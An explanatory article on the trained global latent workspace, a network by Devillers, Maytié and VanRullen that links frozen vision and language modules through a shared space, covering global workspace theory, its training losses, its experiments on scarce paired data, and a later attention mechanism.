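# The trained global latent workspace of Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen

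## Global workspace theory and the plan for a trained version

The global latent workspace is a design for an artificial neural network in which several specialised networks, each trained on its own kind of data, exchange information through one small shared space. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai based the design on global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023), Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen built and tested a version that joins a vision network to a language network. They wrote the paper at CerCo, a brain and cognition laboratory in Toulouse. VanRullen now leads a project there on the same idea, called GLoW, which won an Advanced grant from the European Research Council, according to CerCo's *Rufin VanRullen, winner of an ERC Advanced 2022*.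 The project aims to build workspace models of growing complexity and compare them with networks in the brain, VanRullen writes in *ERC Advanced GLoW*.

### The theory

Baars began by asking why the conscious mind has so little capacity when the brain has so much. People can keep about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, or about four if they can't rehearse them, and a listener who hears a different story in each ear can follow only one. Yet the brain is a huge collection of specialised networks that run in parallel, mostly without awareness.

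Baars (1997), in *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, argues that the brain's specialist processes reach one another through its limited-capacity part. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people hear the electrical activity of a single spinal motor neuron through headphones. Hearing it is enough for them to learn, within half an hour, to make the neuron fire in drumrolls, without knowing how they do it.

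In global workspace theory, specialised modules work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete to put information into a shared workspace that can hold very little at once. Attention selects what enters, based partly on how striking an input is and partly on what the person is trying to do. The workspace then broadcasts the selected information to all the other modules, and according to the theory, this broadcast makes it conscious.

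Baars compares the mind to a theatre. The stage is working memory, the spotlight is attention, and the actors are the thoughts, images and sensations that compete for the light. Only what is in the spotlight is fully conscious. The audience in the dark is made up of unconscious specialists, who all hear the same speech and use it in different ways. The people behind the scenes are unconscious contexts, such as the assumption that light falls from above, which shapes how we see depth. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had argued against a "Cartesian theatre", a single point in the brain where experience comes together. Baars agrees that no such point exists and says his theory does not need one.

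From 1998 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, with several colleagues, worked out where in the brain a workspace might be. They proposed a population of neurons whose long axons link distant processors in both directions. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex but also spread over parietal and other regions. The distinctive idea in this version is ignition. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, describe it as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation" of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while inhibition silences the rest.

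Computer simulations show how this could happen. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) modelled four levels of cortical areas connected in both directions. A very short stimulus sent a pulse up the levels that then died away. When the stimulus lasted beyond a critical duration, the higher areas became active enough to excite the lower areas that had excited them, and this loop sustained itself for 200 to 300 milliseconds. Ignition is therefore all-or-none, and does not just get slightly weaker when a stimulus falls just under the threshold. Recordings from people fit this picture fairly well. According to Mashour and colleagues, brain activity for seen and unseen stimuli diverges suddenly, around 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, though much of the earlier processing can be the same.

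The evidence for the neuronal theory became more mixed with *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), a study of 256 participants. Proponents of the neuronal theory and of a rival had agreed the predictions in advance. One was that the prefrontal cortex should ignite a second time when a picture disappears, because the workspace has to update, but in general it did not. Prefrontal activity did reveal whether people were looking at a face or an object, but mostly not which way the face was turned. Weak measurement is a poor explanation for these results, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures came on, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on measuring consciousness, points out. Ferrante and colleagues did find the predicted kind of synchrony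 between frontal and visual areas. They also concede that their experiment bears on the proposed biology and that the computational core of either theory is hard to test directly. An engineer borrows only that core, so the failed predictions have limited bearing on a trained network.

In his Collège de France lecture course *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene (2026) uses a low-fuel light to show what a global workspace would add to a machine. A driver who notices the light can talk about it, change the route or remember it at the next petrol station. In the car, the same information stays in one circuit, where other programs cannot use it. Dehaene considers conscious access a kind of information processing that a machine could in principle carry out.

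That claim concerns access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and action. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain. Dehaene thinks that global availability is what we experience as a conscious state, so he draws little distinction between the two. The philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme disagree, and suggest that a person may have a felt experience of a strong stimulus without attending to it or being able to report it.

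### Latent spaces and how to join them

A deep network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that keeps the important features of the input and drops the rest. The space of these vectors is the network's latent space. In a good latent space, similar things have nearby vectors, so the vector for "cat" is closer to the vector for "dog" than to the vector for "machine". But two networks that learned separately have incompatible latent spaces, so a language network cannot use the vector a vision network produces for a photograph of a cat.

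The usual remedy is paired data, in which each item in one modality (one kind of input, such as images) comes with its counterpart in another, as a photograph does with its caption. Contrastive learning adjusts the networks until matching items have similar representations and mismatched items have different ones. Unpaired data, such as photographs without captions and sentences without pictures, are much easier to find. A network can learn from them through cycle consistency, in which it translates an item into the other modality and back, and training penalises any difference from the original.

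One hope behind the plan is grounding, which means linking a word or other representation to the sights, sounds and actions that go with it. A language network trained only on text learns which words tend to appear together, and grounding would connect those words to something outside the text.

### The plan

In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020; published in a journal in 2021), VanRullen and Kanai argued that every component of a workspace already existed somewhere in deep learning, but nobody had put the right ones together in the right way.

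The plan begins with two or more pretrained modules, each with its own latent space. They might recognise objects, process language, store memories or control a robot arm. VanRullen and Kanai prefer generative modules, which can also produce an image, a sentence or a movement from a latent representation. A network that can only classify its inputs could take part in the workspace but could not act on what it received, or imagine anything.

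The global latent workspace is an intermediate space between the modules that belongs to no modality. Translation from one module to another goes through it. Translating directly between ten modules would require ninety translators, one for each direction of each pair, whereas a shared space requires only ten encoders and ten decoders. VanRullen and Kanai expected the space to have about as many dimensions as a single module's latent space, perhaps more, but far fewer than all the modules' spaces combined. This corresponds to the limited capacity of Baars's stage. Because the workspace can't hold everything from every module at once, the system needs a way to select what enters it.

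An attention mechanism determines which modules connect to the workspace. It works as in the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, where one part of the network produces a query vector, other parts produce key vectors, and information passes where key and query match. In the plan, the workspace derives a query from its representation of the current task, each module offers a key, and a module whose key matches the query gets connected. Very salient inputs, such as a loud noise or a sudden movement, get a "master key" that overrides any query, so that they get through even when they have nothing to do with the task. The paper leaves open how the system should learn to produce good keys and queries, but lists several candidate objectives, from reward to self-prediction.

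For every module, the workspace keeps an internal copy, which is a vector in that module's own format. When attention connects the module, a change in either the copy or the module's latent space changes the other. When the module is disconnected, its copy can still receive translations from the shared space, but the module keeps running unaffected.

Broadcast is then automatic. As soon as a vector enters from one module, the workspace translates it into the format of every other module and writes the results into their internal copies. The information is now available to every module, but not every module necessarily uses it. For example, people do not say every word that comes to mind or make every movement they could.

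The paper's example is the sight of a tiger. Before the tiger appears, the current task has already connected some modules and left others disconnected. Suppose vision is connected. When the tiger comes into view, the vision module recognises it and passes its latent vector into the internal copy for vision. Translation follows at once, so the copy for language now holds the vector for the word "tiger" and the copy for movement holds a plan to flee. The system flees only if the motor module is connected at that moment, and says the word only if the speech module is. If another task had left vision disconnected, vision would first have had to be connected, and the master key is for emergencies of this sort.

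The process does not stop with one round of translation. Each internal copy feeds back into the shared space and may alter it, and the altered contents go out again. VanRullen and Kanai suggest that this reverberation might be what ignition is. It is only a suggestion, and the paper specifies no threshold of the kind that made the response all-or-none in the simulations by Dehaene and Changeux. The same loop also supplies a training signal, because every translation that comes back can be compared with what went out. (Whether a finished system would be conscious is, for VanRullen and Kanai, an empirical question whose answer depends on the measure.)

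### Why translation without pairs is the central problem

All of this depends on accurate translations between modules, but for many combinations of modules no one could collect the matched examples needed to train them. VanRullen and Kanai point out that no smell regularly accompanies a given state of a video game, yet people immediately understand what it means to say that a player's position stinks. This problem would arise constantly in a workspace with many modules, so they treat unsupervised translation, which learns without matched examples, as the core challenge for any artificial workspace.

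VanRullen and Kanai thought this was possible because of work in machine translation. Speakers of French and Japanese live in the same physical world, so in both languages the words for cats and dogs should be close together and words for machines further away. If the two latent spaces have nearly the same shape, a program can in principle align them without a dictionary. Researchers had already trained translation systems this way, using cycle consistency as part of the method. VanRullen and Kanai proposed treating vision, language and movement as if they were different languages, and adding any available paired examples.

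Cycle consistency does not guarantee correct matches, however. A dictionary that swaps "cat" and "dog" in both directions still returns every word to itself. Finding the correct match requires further information, such as the geometry of the two spaces or a few known pairs.

Later work suggests that geometry can greatly help align latent spaces, at least for text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between the latent spaces of different text encoders through a shared space, without paired data. They trained each translator on two separate sets of a million text passages. On new passages from the same source, the correct vector was the nearest of about 8,000 candidates in 82 to 100% of cases, depending on the encoders. However, cycle consistency was only one of four training objectives, and another preserved the distances between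 items. Training was also unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best run. On hospital records, which are quite different from the training text, accuracy for one pair of encoders fell to 1%.

Images and text are harder to match, because a picture and a sentence seldom carry the same information. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) found that existing vision and language models can often be matched without paired examples. They also built an image classifier that reached non-trivial accuracy without any image-text labels. They call the work a feasibility study, and they searched for the sets of items most likely to match successfully. The 2021 proposal therefore looks sounder than it did, but a few image-text pairs are still worth having.

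### How many pairs people get

The practical case for the Toulouse network concerns how many of those pairs training requires. CLIP, the OpenAI model that popularized contrastive learning of images and text, learned from 400 million captioned images, and Devillers and colleagues note that some later systems used more than four billion. They argue that people manage with only sparse experience of matched sights and words.

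Recordings from young children roughly support this. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 325 hours of speech in video from cameras worn by 19 children between 5 and 36 months old. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched what the camera showed, after checking its scores against human judgements. Only about 12.6% of adult utterances matched closely. Much of the rest was talk between adults, or about things that were somewhere else, such as the cows the family would see in Ohio. The true share may be a little higher, since human judges could match some pairs that CLIP scored low. Even at one utterance in eight, a child would hear many that match over the course of childhood, but far fewer than the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP.

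The pairs children do get are also often poorly timed. *Objects Before Words* (2026) observes that the object a caregiver names is often out of frame at that moment and appears shortly before or after. Yet moments of clear labelling seem to matter a great deal. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a CLIP-style model learned basic word meanings from about 60 hours of one child's recordings, and learned disproportionately from the examples where the named object was in view.

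A child also sees many things that nobody names and often hears people talk about things that are out of sight. Contrastive learning on pairs uses neither kind of experience. Devillers and colleagues built their network to find out how few pairs it would need if it could also learn from unpaired images and sentences.

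## How the network is built and trained

The network consists of two frozen modules, one for images and one for text, and four small trained networks that connect them to the workspace. Most experiments use computer-generated pictures of one coloured shape on a black background, each with a generated description. For example, a picture might show a tiny yellow triangle at the centre right, pointing left, with a sentence describing it.

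### From picture and sentence to workspace

The picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Devillers and colleagues compress it to 12 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce its input to a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them. Twelve are enough because eight attributes (shape, size, two coordinates, angle and three colour values) describe any of these pictures completely. The autoencoder is variational, so training also pushes the 12 numbers towards a standard normal distribution, which the team hoped would make the space easier to align with another one.

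BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, first turns the sentence into 768 numbers. Many of these concern grammar and wording, which have no counterpart in the picture, so a second variational autoencoder compresses the 768 numbers to 12. Devillers and colleagues also trained this compressor to predict the shape's attributes and the 39 choices of wording and order behind each sentence. They weighted these predictions a million times as heavily as rebuilding the BERT vector. The attribute labels came from the same values that produced the pictures, so training on them probably made the text space easier to match with the image space than training on sentences alone would have. In a simpler version of the task, which the team calls proto-language, a list of 11 attribute values replaces the sentence and there is no text network.

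The team then froze both modules, so each picture and each sentence keeps the same 12 numbers throughout the rest of training. The code repository, *Bim GW* by bdvllrs, has a script that computes these numbers once and stores them.

The image module represents a picture as 12 numbers, x, and the text module represents a sentence as 12 numbers, y. An encoder e_v (v for vision) turns x into a workspace vector, and an encoder e_t (t for text) does the same for y. The decoders d_v and d_t turn workspace vectors back into the formats of the image and text modules. All four are plain feed-forward networks with 12 inputs, 12 outputs and 256 units in each hidden layer. The workspace therefore has as many dimensions as one module's latent space, which is at the low end of what VanRullen and Kanai had suggested.

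These trained parts are small. A follow-up paper that used slightly narrower layers, *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* (Maytié, Devillers and colleagues, 2024), lists about 35,000 parameters per encoder, compared with nearly six million for the image autoencoder.

To turn the sentence into a picture, the system computes d_v(e_t(y)) and passes the result to the frozen image decoder, which produces pixels. To go from picture to text, it computes d_t(e_v(x)), which gives 12 numbers in the text module's format. The text module can't convert these directly into a sentence, but its classifiers can recover the attributes and wording choices from them. Only one modality enters the workspace at a time, so there is no competition for entry, and Devillers and colleagues left out the attention mechanism of the original plan.

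Whether the encoders share a workspace depends on the training objectives, not the wiring. Both encoders produce 12 numbers, but they could encode information in completely different ways, and the system would then have two separate spaces of the same size.

### The four properties

Devillers and colleagues define four properties that a network joining two modalities should have. In the formulas below, x is a picture and y is its matching sentence.

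| Property | Starting from the picture | Starting from the sentence | Needs pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | d_t(e_v(x)) = y | d_v(e_t(y)) = x | Yes |
| Alignment | e_v(x) = e_t(y) | e_t(y) = e_v(x) | Yes |
| Demi-cycle consistency | d_v(e_v(x)) = x | d_t(e_t(y)) = y | No |
| Cycle consistency | d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) = x | d_t(e_v(d_v(e_t(y)))) = y | No |

Alignment also requires mismatched pictures and sentences to get different vectors. Otherwise, a network could align every matching pair by encoding all inputs as the same vector.

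Translation and cycle consistency are not enough for a shared space, as a made-up example with single numbers shows. The picture and the matching sentence are both the number 2, so x = y = 2. The image encoder and the text decoder leave a number unchanged, so e_v(x) = x and d_t(z) = z. The text encoder and the image decoder flip its sign, so e_t(y) = −y and d_v(z) = −z.

Translation is perfect in both directions. From picture to sentence, 2 stays 2 throughout. From sentence to picture, 2 becomes −2 in the workspace, and the image decoder turns it back into 2. A full cycle runs one translation after the other, so it also returns 2. But the picture's workspace vector is 2 and the sentence's is −2, so anything trained to use the picture's vector would get the wrong input from the sentence.

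The demi-cycle shows the problem. Encoding the picture gives 2, and the image decoder turns that into −2, which is not the original picture. Encoding and decoding the sentence doesn't return the original either.

### The losses

Each property has a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from having it. The translation loss is the average squared error between d_t(e_v(x)) and y over all the pairs, averaged with the same quantity for the other direction. For proto-language, the shape category gets a classification loss instead. The demi-cycle and cycle losses are also squared errors, but they use every picture and sentence, paired or not.

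For alignment, Devillers and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which they print as

L_cont = − Σ_i Σ_j ℓ( e_v(x_i) · e_t(y_j) / (‖e_v(x_i)‖ ‖e_t(y_j)‖), q_ij )

ℓ(p, q) = q log(p) + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where q_ij is 1 if picture i and sentence j match and 0 if they do not. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two workspace vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The purpose of the loss is to bring the cosine close to 1 for matching pairs and close to 0 for all others.

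The formula doesn't quite work as written. A matching pair can have a negative cosine, especially early in training, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The formula would also give mismatched pairs a lower loss when their vectors are opposite than when they are at right angles. The code probably used something closer to the CLIP loss, since Maytié and colleagues say they use that loss and follow the earlier implementation.

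*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes that loss. For each image in a batch, the loss converts the similarities to all the captions into probabilities, and it falls as the correct caption's probability rises. It does the same for each caption, comparing it with all the images. Negative cosines are not a problem, because the correct match only has to be more similar than the others.

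In both versions, the loss depends only on the directions of the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 2 and 5 would count as perfectly aligned, although the alignment property requires them to be equal.

The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = α_tr L_tr + α_cont L_cont + α_dcy L_dcy + α_cy L_cy

Devillers and colleagues fixed the translation weight at 1. For each of the other losses in use, they tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 on the shapes data and kept those that gave the best translation and alignment. They later found that a low weight for the contrastive loss and 1 for the others worked in most of their experiments. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, used 0.01 for the contrastive loss and 1 for the other three. The best balance seems to depend on the amount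 of paired data. On the same shapes, Maytié and colleagues raised the weight of both cycle losses from 5 to 10 when they cut the paired data to a hundredth.

The network is trained on equal amounts of paired and unpaired data, however few pairs are available. With only 50 pairs, the smallest number the team tried, training repeats the same 50 while the unpaired items keep changing.

### How the properties depend on one another

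The four properties overlap, and this is the main argument for training on all of them at once. Devillers and colleagues state four relations, which hold for matched pairs:

- **R1: translation implies cycle consistency.** Translating x gives y, and translating y gives x, so d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) = d_v(e_t(y)) = x.
- **R2: translation and alignment imply demi-cycle consistency.** By alignment d_v(e_v(x)) = d_v(e_t(y)), and by translation this equals x.
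- **R3: translation and demi-cycle consistency imply alignment, if at least one decoder is injective.** Both d_t(e_v(x)) and d_t(e_t(y)) equal y, so if d_t is injective, e_v(x) = e_t(y). The same proof works with d_v.
- **R4: alignment and demi-cycle consistency imply translation.** By alignment d_t(e_v(x)) = d_t(e_t(y)), and by the demi-cycle this equals y.

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. R3 requires an injective decoder because a decoder might otherwise ignore part of the workspace. If both decoders ignored the twelfth number, the picture's vector and the sentence's vector could differ in that number without affecting any output. In discussing the results, the paper says that the encoders must be injective, but the proof requires it of a decoder. In the example with 2 and −2, both decoders are injective and translation is perfect, but alignment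 is missing, so R3 implies that a demi-cycle must fail.

R4 is the most useful relation when pairs are scarce, because the network can learn demi-cycles from any picture or sentence, paired or not. Wherever it also aligns the two modalities, it translates correctly between them.

Accurate translation in both directions ensures that full cycles return the original item, but full cycles can succeed even when the encoders are aligned and translation fails. Suppose a picture and its matching sentence are both represented by the number 2, both encoders leave a number unchanged, and both decoders flip its sign. The picture and the sentence then share the workspace vector 2. A full cycle flips the sign twice and returns 2, but a single translation flips it once and returns −2. Full cycles are still useful for training because each one passes through both encoders and both decoders, and so trains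 more of the network than a demi-cycle does. They also push the two translations to undo each other on items that have no partner.

These statements are about exact properties, but a trained network has them only approximately. With ordinary language, the properties can't all be exact. Two triangles of slightly different sizes may both be described as "small". Alignment would then give both pictures the workspace vector of that description, and no decoder could recover two different pictures from one vector. Proto-language avoids this problem because each picture has exactly one list of attributes.

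### Why some pairs are necessary

Two of the four losses need no pairs, but Devillers and colleagues argue that these two are not enough on their own. Their example matches the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, where the right matching is a with 1, b with 2 and c with 3. There are six ways to match the letters one-to-one with the numbers, and all six are perfectly cycle-consistent, like the dictionary that swaps "cat" and "dog". Knowing that a goes with 1 and c goes with 3 leaves only the right matching.

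This problem was familiar from image translation. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method for training a network to turn one kind of image into another without paired examples. The method combines cycle consistency with a test of whether the translated images, taken together, look like real images of the target kind.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that even this combination can leave many exact solutions. A perfect pair of translators can be altered by shuffling the inputs before translation, in a way that leaves their overall distribution unchanged, and undoing the shuffle on the way back. The outputs still have the right distribution and every item still returns to itself, but the individual matches are now wrong. The proof applies whenever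 such a shuffle exists. One of their examples is a normal distribution equally wide in all directions, which is unchanged by any rotation. Variational autoencoders push their latent vectors towards this distribution, so the choice to use them, which was meant to make alignment easier, may also make it more ambiguous.

The Toulouse network has even less information to learn from without paired examples, because none of its losses measures whether a translated vector resembles a real one.

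The letters example shows why pairs help, but not why a few should be enough. Elimination alone would require two pairs for three letters and 499,999 pairs for half a million pictures. But neural networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, so each pair also constrains the matches of nearby inputs. If the correct translation between two 12-number spaces were linear, for example, 12 pairs with linearly independent inputs would determine it completely, for any number of pictures. The encoders and decoders here are not linear, so they need more pairs.

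*SOTAlign* (2026) supports the same division of labour on larger models. It uses simple linear methods to find a meaningful alignment between frozen vision and language encoders from very few pairs, then improves it with large amounts of unpaired data.

Cycle losses cannot determine from unpaired data how two latent spaces match, but other methods can use the geometry of the spaces to do so, as VanRullen and Kanai had hoped. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) matched vision and text encoders from geometry alone. Fitting each pair of encoders separately failed in 68 of 105 attempts, but every pair aligned when they pooled the encoders of each modality and fitted one map between the two pools. The Toulouse system has only one encoder per modality, so a few labelled examples still look like the safer choice.

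### What counts as a workspace

Devillers and colleagues set two conditions for calling a network with two modalities a global workspace. The first is alignment, which means that the same content must get the same vector whether it arrives as a picture or a sentence. The second is broadcast, which requires trained decoders that carry the contents back to the modules. Of the four properties, the network must therefore have alignment and at least one of translation, demi-cycle consistency and cycle consistency.

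This excludes CLIP, which has image and text encoders that map into a common space but no decoder that maps out of it. CLIP can pick the best caption from a list by comparing vectors, but it can't turn an image's vector into a text vector that a language module could use.

The decoders should also affect what the encoders keep. A contrastive loss rewards only information that helps match a picture with its sentence, so an encoder can discard a triangle's exact size if the sentence just calls it small. A demi-cycle has to rebuild the picture's own vector, which is impossible without the exact size. Devillers and colleagues therefore expect the workspace to represent everything in either modality, whereas CLIP tends to keep only what the two share. The workspace can't fully do this if matching vectors must also be identical, because the two triangles that share a description would then have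 the same vector. Training can therefore only reach a compromise.

By this criterion, whether the network has a workspace depends on its training losses, so Devillers and colleagues could add or remove the workspace without changing the architecture. They mainly compared four versions. The first is trained only on the translation loss and has no workspace. The second adds the full-cycle loss, which lets it learn from unpaired data, but it still has no common space. The third combines the translation and contrastive losses and has a workspace, but it learns only from paired data. The fourth adds the cycle and demi-cycle losses to those two, so its workspace also learns from unpaired data.

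## What the experiments found, and what later versions added

Devillers and colleagues compared the four versions on two artificial datasets and then tried the full version on photographs.

### The datasets

Simple Shapes, the collection of coloured shapes on black backgrounds, has 500,000 pictures with matching descriptions. To make the descriptions realistic, the team collected 100 from people who were asked to describe some of the pictures well enough for someone else to reproduce them. The team then wrote a text generator that imitates these descriptions. The generator uses 141 colour names, a seven-by-seven grid of positions and several names for each shape, such as "kite" for a diamond.

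Factory has 200,000 pairs. Its pictures come from a robot simulator and are larger, at 128 by 128 pixels. They show the same factory floor from the same angle, and only the position, orientation and colour of one table change. A sentence might describe the table as near the oil barrels. An ordinary autoencoder reproduced the background well but not the table, so the team made the image module learn the fixed background separately and subtract it first.

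The team trained on about 113,000 real photographs from COCO Captions, each with five captions written by people. Existing autoencoders for natural photographs were too inaccurate or took too much computation to run, so the team used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and BGE, a text encoder. Neither can turn a vector back into a picture or a sentence, so the COCO experiments measure how well the system finds the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption.

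### How many pairs the unpaired data replace

The team trained each version on the two artificial datasets with different numbers of pairs, starting from 50, and tested the Simple Shapes models on the same 1,000 pictures and descriptions. The versions with cycle losses also used the rest of each dataset as unpaired data.

With proto-language on Simple Shapes, 5,000 pairs plus unpaired data gave about the same translation error as 30,000 pairs alone, a sixfold reduction in the pairs needed. With ordinary sentences, the reduction was 4.5-fold. On Factory, it was about sevenfold with proto-language, measured at 200 pairs, and 4.3-fold with sentences. These figures are rough. For example, the team didn't train a model on exactly 30,000 pairs, so that number must be an estimate from the results for 10,000 and 50,000.

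This saving comes from the cycle losses and doesn't require a workspace. The version trained on translation and full cycles has no common space, yet it also needs fewer pairs than the translation-only version. The 4.3-fold figure comes from comparing these two versions.

The workspace contributes alignment, meaning that matching pictures and sentences get similar vectors. Of the four versions, only the two trained with a contrastive loss achieved this. According to relation R3, training on translation and demi-cycles alone should also produce alignment, but a fifth version trained this way was only partly aligned, perhaps because the network didn't generalise perfectly to new items. The results fit R1 and R2 better. Every version improved at full cycles as the number of pairs grew, and training on translation and alignment greatly reduced the demi-cycle error even without a demi-cycle loss.

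Extra unpaired data can make up for a shortage of pairs only up to a point. With 5,000 pairs on Simple Shapes, the gains levelled off at around 50,000 items, a tenth of the dataset. With 200 pairs on Factory, about 10,000 items were enough. The levelling-off point would probably be higher for photographs, which vary in many more ways than the images in these two datasets.

The GLoW project's later report, published on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, cites the same paper but gives the saving as 5 to 10 times. The paper reports 4 to 7 times, the range its experiments support.

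Each of these results on artificial data comes from a single training run, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain a four- to sevenfold saving that appeared on two datasets and with two kinds of language. A bigger concern is that the pictures and descriptions match so neatly. In proto-language every picture has exactly one description, and even the generated sentences list the same few attributes each time. The method already worked less well with sentences, and Devillers and colleagues ask whether it would work at all for matching Impressionist paintings with Baudelaire's poems.

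### What the shared vectors are good for

The odd-one-out test shows why alignment matters. It uses three pictures from Simple Shapes. Two share at least one attribute, such as colour or orientation, and the third differs from both in every attribute. The team froze the encoders and trained a small classifier, on pictures alone, to pick the odd one out from the three workspace vectors.

When the test also used pictures, all four versions did about equally well, so the workspace made little difference. With 10,000 or more pairs in their earlier training, they beat a network of the same size whose encoder the team had trained specifically for this task.

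Then the team replaced the pictures with sentences, without retraining anything. The versions with a workspace still did well, but the two without one got much worse, which is the same failure as in the example with 2 and −2. The same happened with two sentences and one picture. The versions without a workspace still stayed above the one-in-three chance level. The team guesses that their classifiers had partly learned to pick the vector furthest from the other two, which can work even if pictures and sentences use different codes.

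Another test was to classify shapes as eggs, triangles or diamonds, with all 500,000 pairs available for training the workspace. The team used two methods. One trained a linear classifier on workspace vectors. The other, zero-shot classification, needed no new training. For each shape, the team averaged the vectors of 100 sentences, then assigned each picture the shape whose average was most similar to the picture's own vector. They averaged the vectors either before or after encoding them into the workspace.

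| Losses used in training | Linear classifier, pictures | Linear classifier, sentences | Zero-shot, averaged after encoding | Zero-shot, averaged before encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 84.8% |
| Translation and contrastive | 99.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
| Contrastive only | 89.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% | 59.5% |

The contrastive-only version did worst throughout. The team had expected it to lose details that only one modality contains, but it also partly lost the shape, which both the picture and the sentence specify. Apparently a network can match most pictures with their sentences without representing the shape in a way that a simple classifier can read.

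The team treats this version as a stand-in for CLIP because it is trained with the same kind of loss. But it is a small network of their own, trained on the same shapes as the other versions, and they did not include OpenAI's released model in the comparison. Maytié's October 2024 slides fairly describe the team's version as "CLIP-like". The CORDIS report says the system improved on "state-of-the-art multimodal AI systems like CLIP", but these experiments can't support that claim.

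On COCO, the team kept only 20% of the training images and captions paired. In a test with 1,000 images, the full version ranked a correct caption among its top five for 65.1% of the images, compared with 62.5% for the contrastive-only version. These figures are averages over five runs, so they are steadier than the results on shapes. The full version's small lead may come partly from extra data, because it also learned from the unpaired 80%, which the contrastive-only version could not use.

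A final test removed that advantage by giving both versions all the pairs. The team then trained a linear classifier to sort images from ImageNet, a standard collection, into its 1,000 categories, using only the images' workspace vectors. Accuracy was 55.7% for the full version and 50.3% for the contrastive-only one. ResNet-50 had already been trained on ImageNet, so the result mostly shows how much of what the image module learned is retained in the workspace, although the team calls this a test outside the training domain. As the team had expected, the workspace retains more when the network also has to decode.

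### An attention mechanism

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues let several modalities into the workspace at once and added a small attention mechanism that determines how much each one contributes. The modalities in their version of Simple Shapes are pictures, sentences and lists of attributes.

Each encoder produces a workspace vector g_i. The workspace combines them into a single vector,

z = tanh( Σ_i α_i g_i )

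where the weights α_i are at least 0 and add up to 1, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The mechanism computes the weights in four steps:

1. It combines all the vectors with equal weights, which gives a first draft of the workspace, z_init.
2. It multiplies the draft by a learned matrix Q to get a query, q = Q z_init, and multiplies each modality's vector by another learned matrix K to get a key, k_i = K g_i. All modalities share the same K.
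3. It scores each modality by the dot product of its key with the query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights: α_i = exp(k_i · q) / Σ_j exp(k_j · q).
4. It combines the vectors again with the new weights.

Results from an earlier version, reported in Maytié's slides, show why the draft is useful. With a single pass, that version named the shape correctly 97% of the time when the noise always had the same pattern, but only 37% of the time when the pattern varied, which is close to guessing. Adding a second pass, with a query based on the result of the first, raised the 37% to 89%.

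Bertin-Johannet and colleagues wanted to know how much attention could do by itself, so they trained the system in stages. Using clean data, they first trained the workspace with random weights and froze it, then trained classifiers for shape, colour, size, position and rotation and froze them. Finally, they added noise to two of the three modalities and trained the attention mechanism to keep the classifiers accurate. This last stage adjusted 4,544 parameters. Two earlier methods for combining modalities, DynMM and GMU, had 92,578 and 113,340 parameters, all trained on the noisy data.

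The attention mechanism did well at the noise levels it was trained on and beat both rivals at most other levels. However, the parameter counts understate the system's size because they cover only the last stage. With the classifiers included, the total on Simple Shapes is 68,764. On the film dataset MM-IMDb, the system has 7.98 million parameters in total, more than either rival.

The trained attention mechanism also transferred. After training on only one of the five classification tasks, it helped just as much on the other four. In another experiment, one modality was always noisy during training, so training never rewarded relying on it. When that modality was the clean one at test time, accuracy fell by less than 5%, while DynMM and GMU did much worse. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues credit the common space and the shared matrix K. Since vectors from all modalities have the same format,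 a mechanism that has learned to recognise clean vectors from one modality can recognise them from another.

They also tested the system without added noise on MM-IMDb, where the task is to predict a film's genres from its poster and plot summary. The measure is macro-F1, which combines the share of predicted genres that are correct with the share of correct genres that the system finds, averaged over the 23 genres. The system scored 65.34 with attention and 60.41 without it, compared with 63.30 for the best other method they list.

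They warn against reading this as a ranking, because the workspace used the genre labels as a third modality during training. The system never received them as input at test time, but two of the main competing methods did not train with labels in this way. Both of the Toulouse system's scores had this advantage, so comparing them with each other is fairer. However, "without attention" here means random weights, and fixed equal weights might have been harder to beat.

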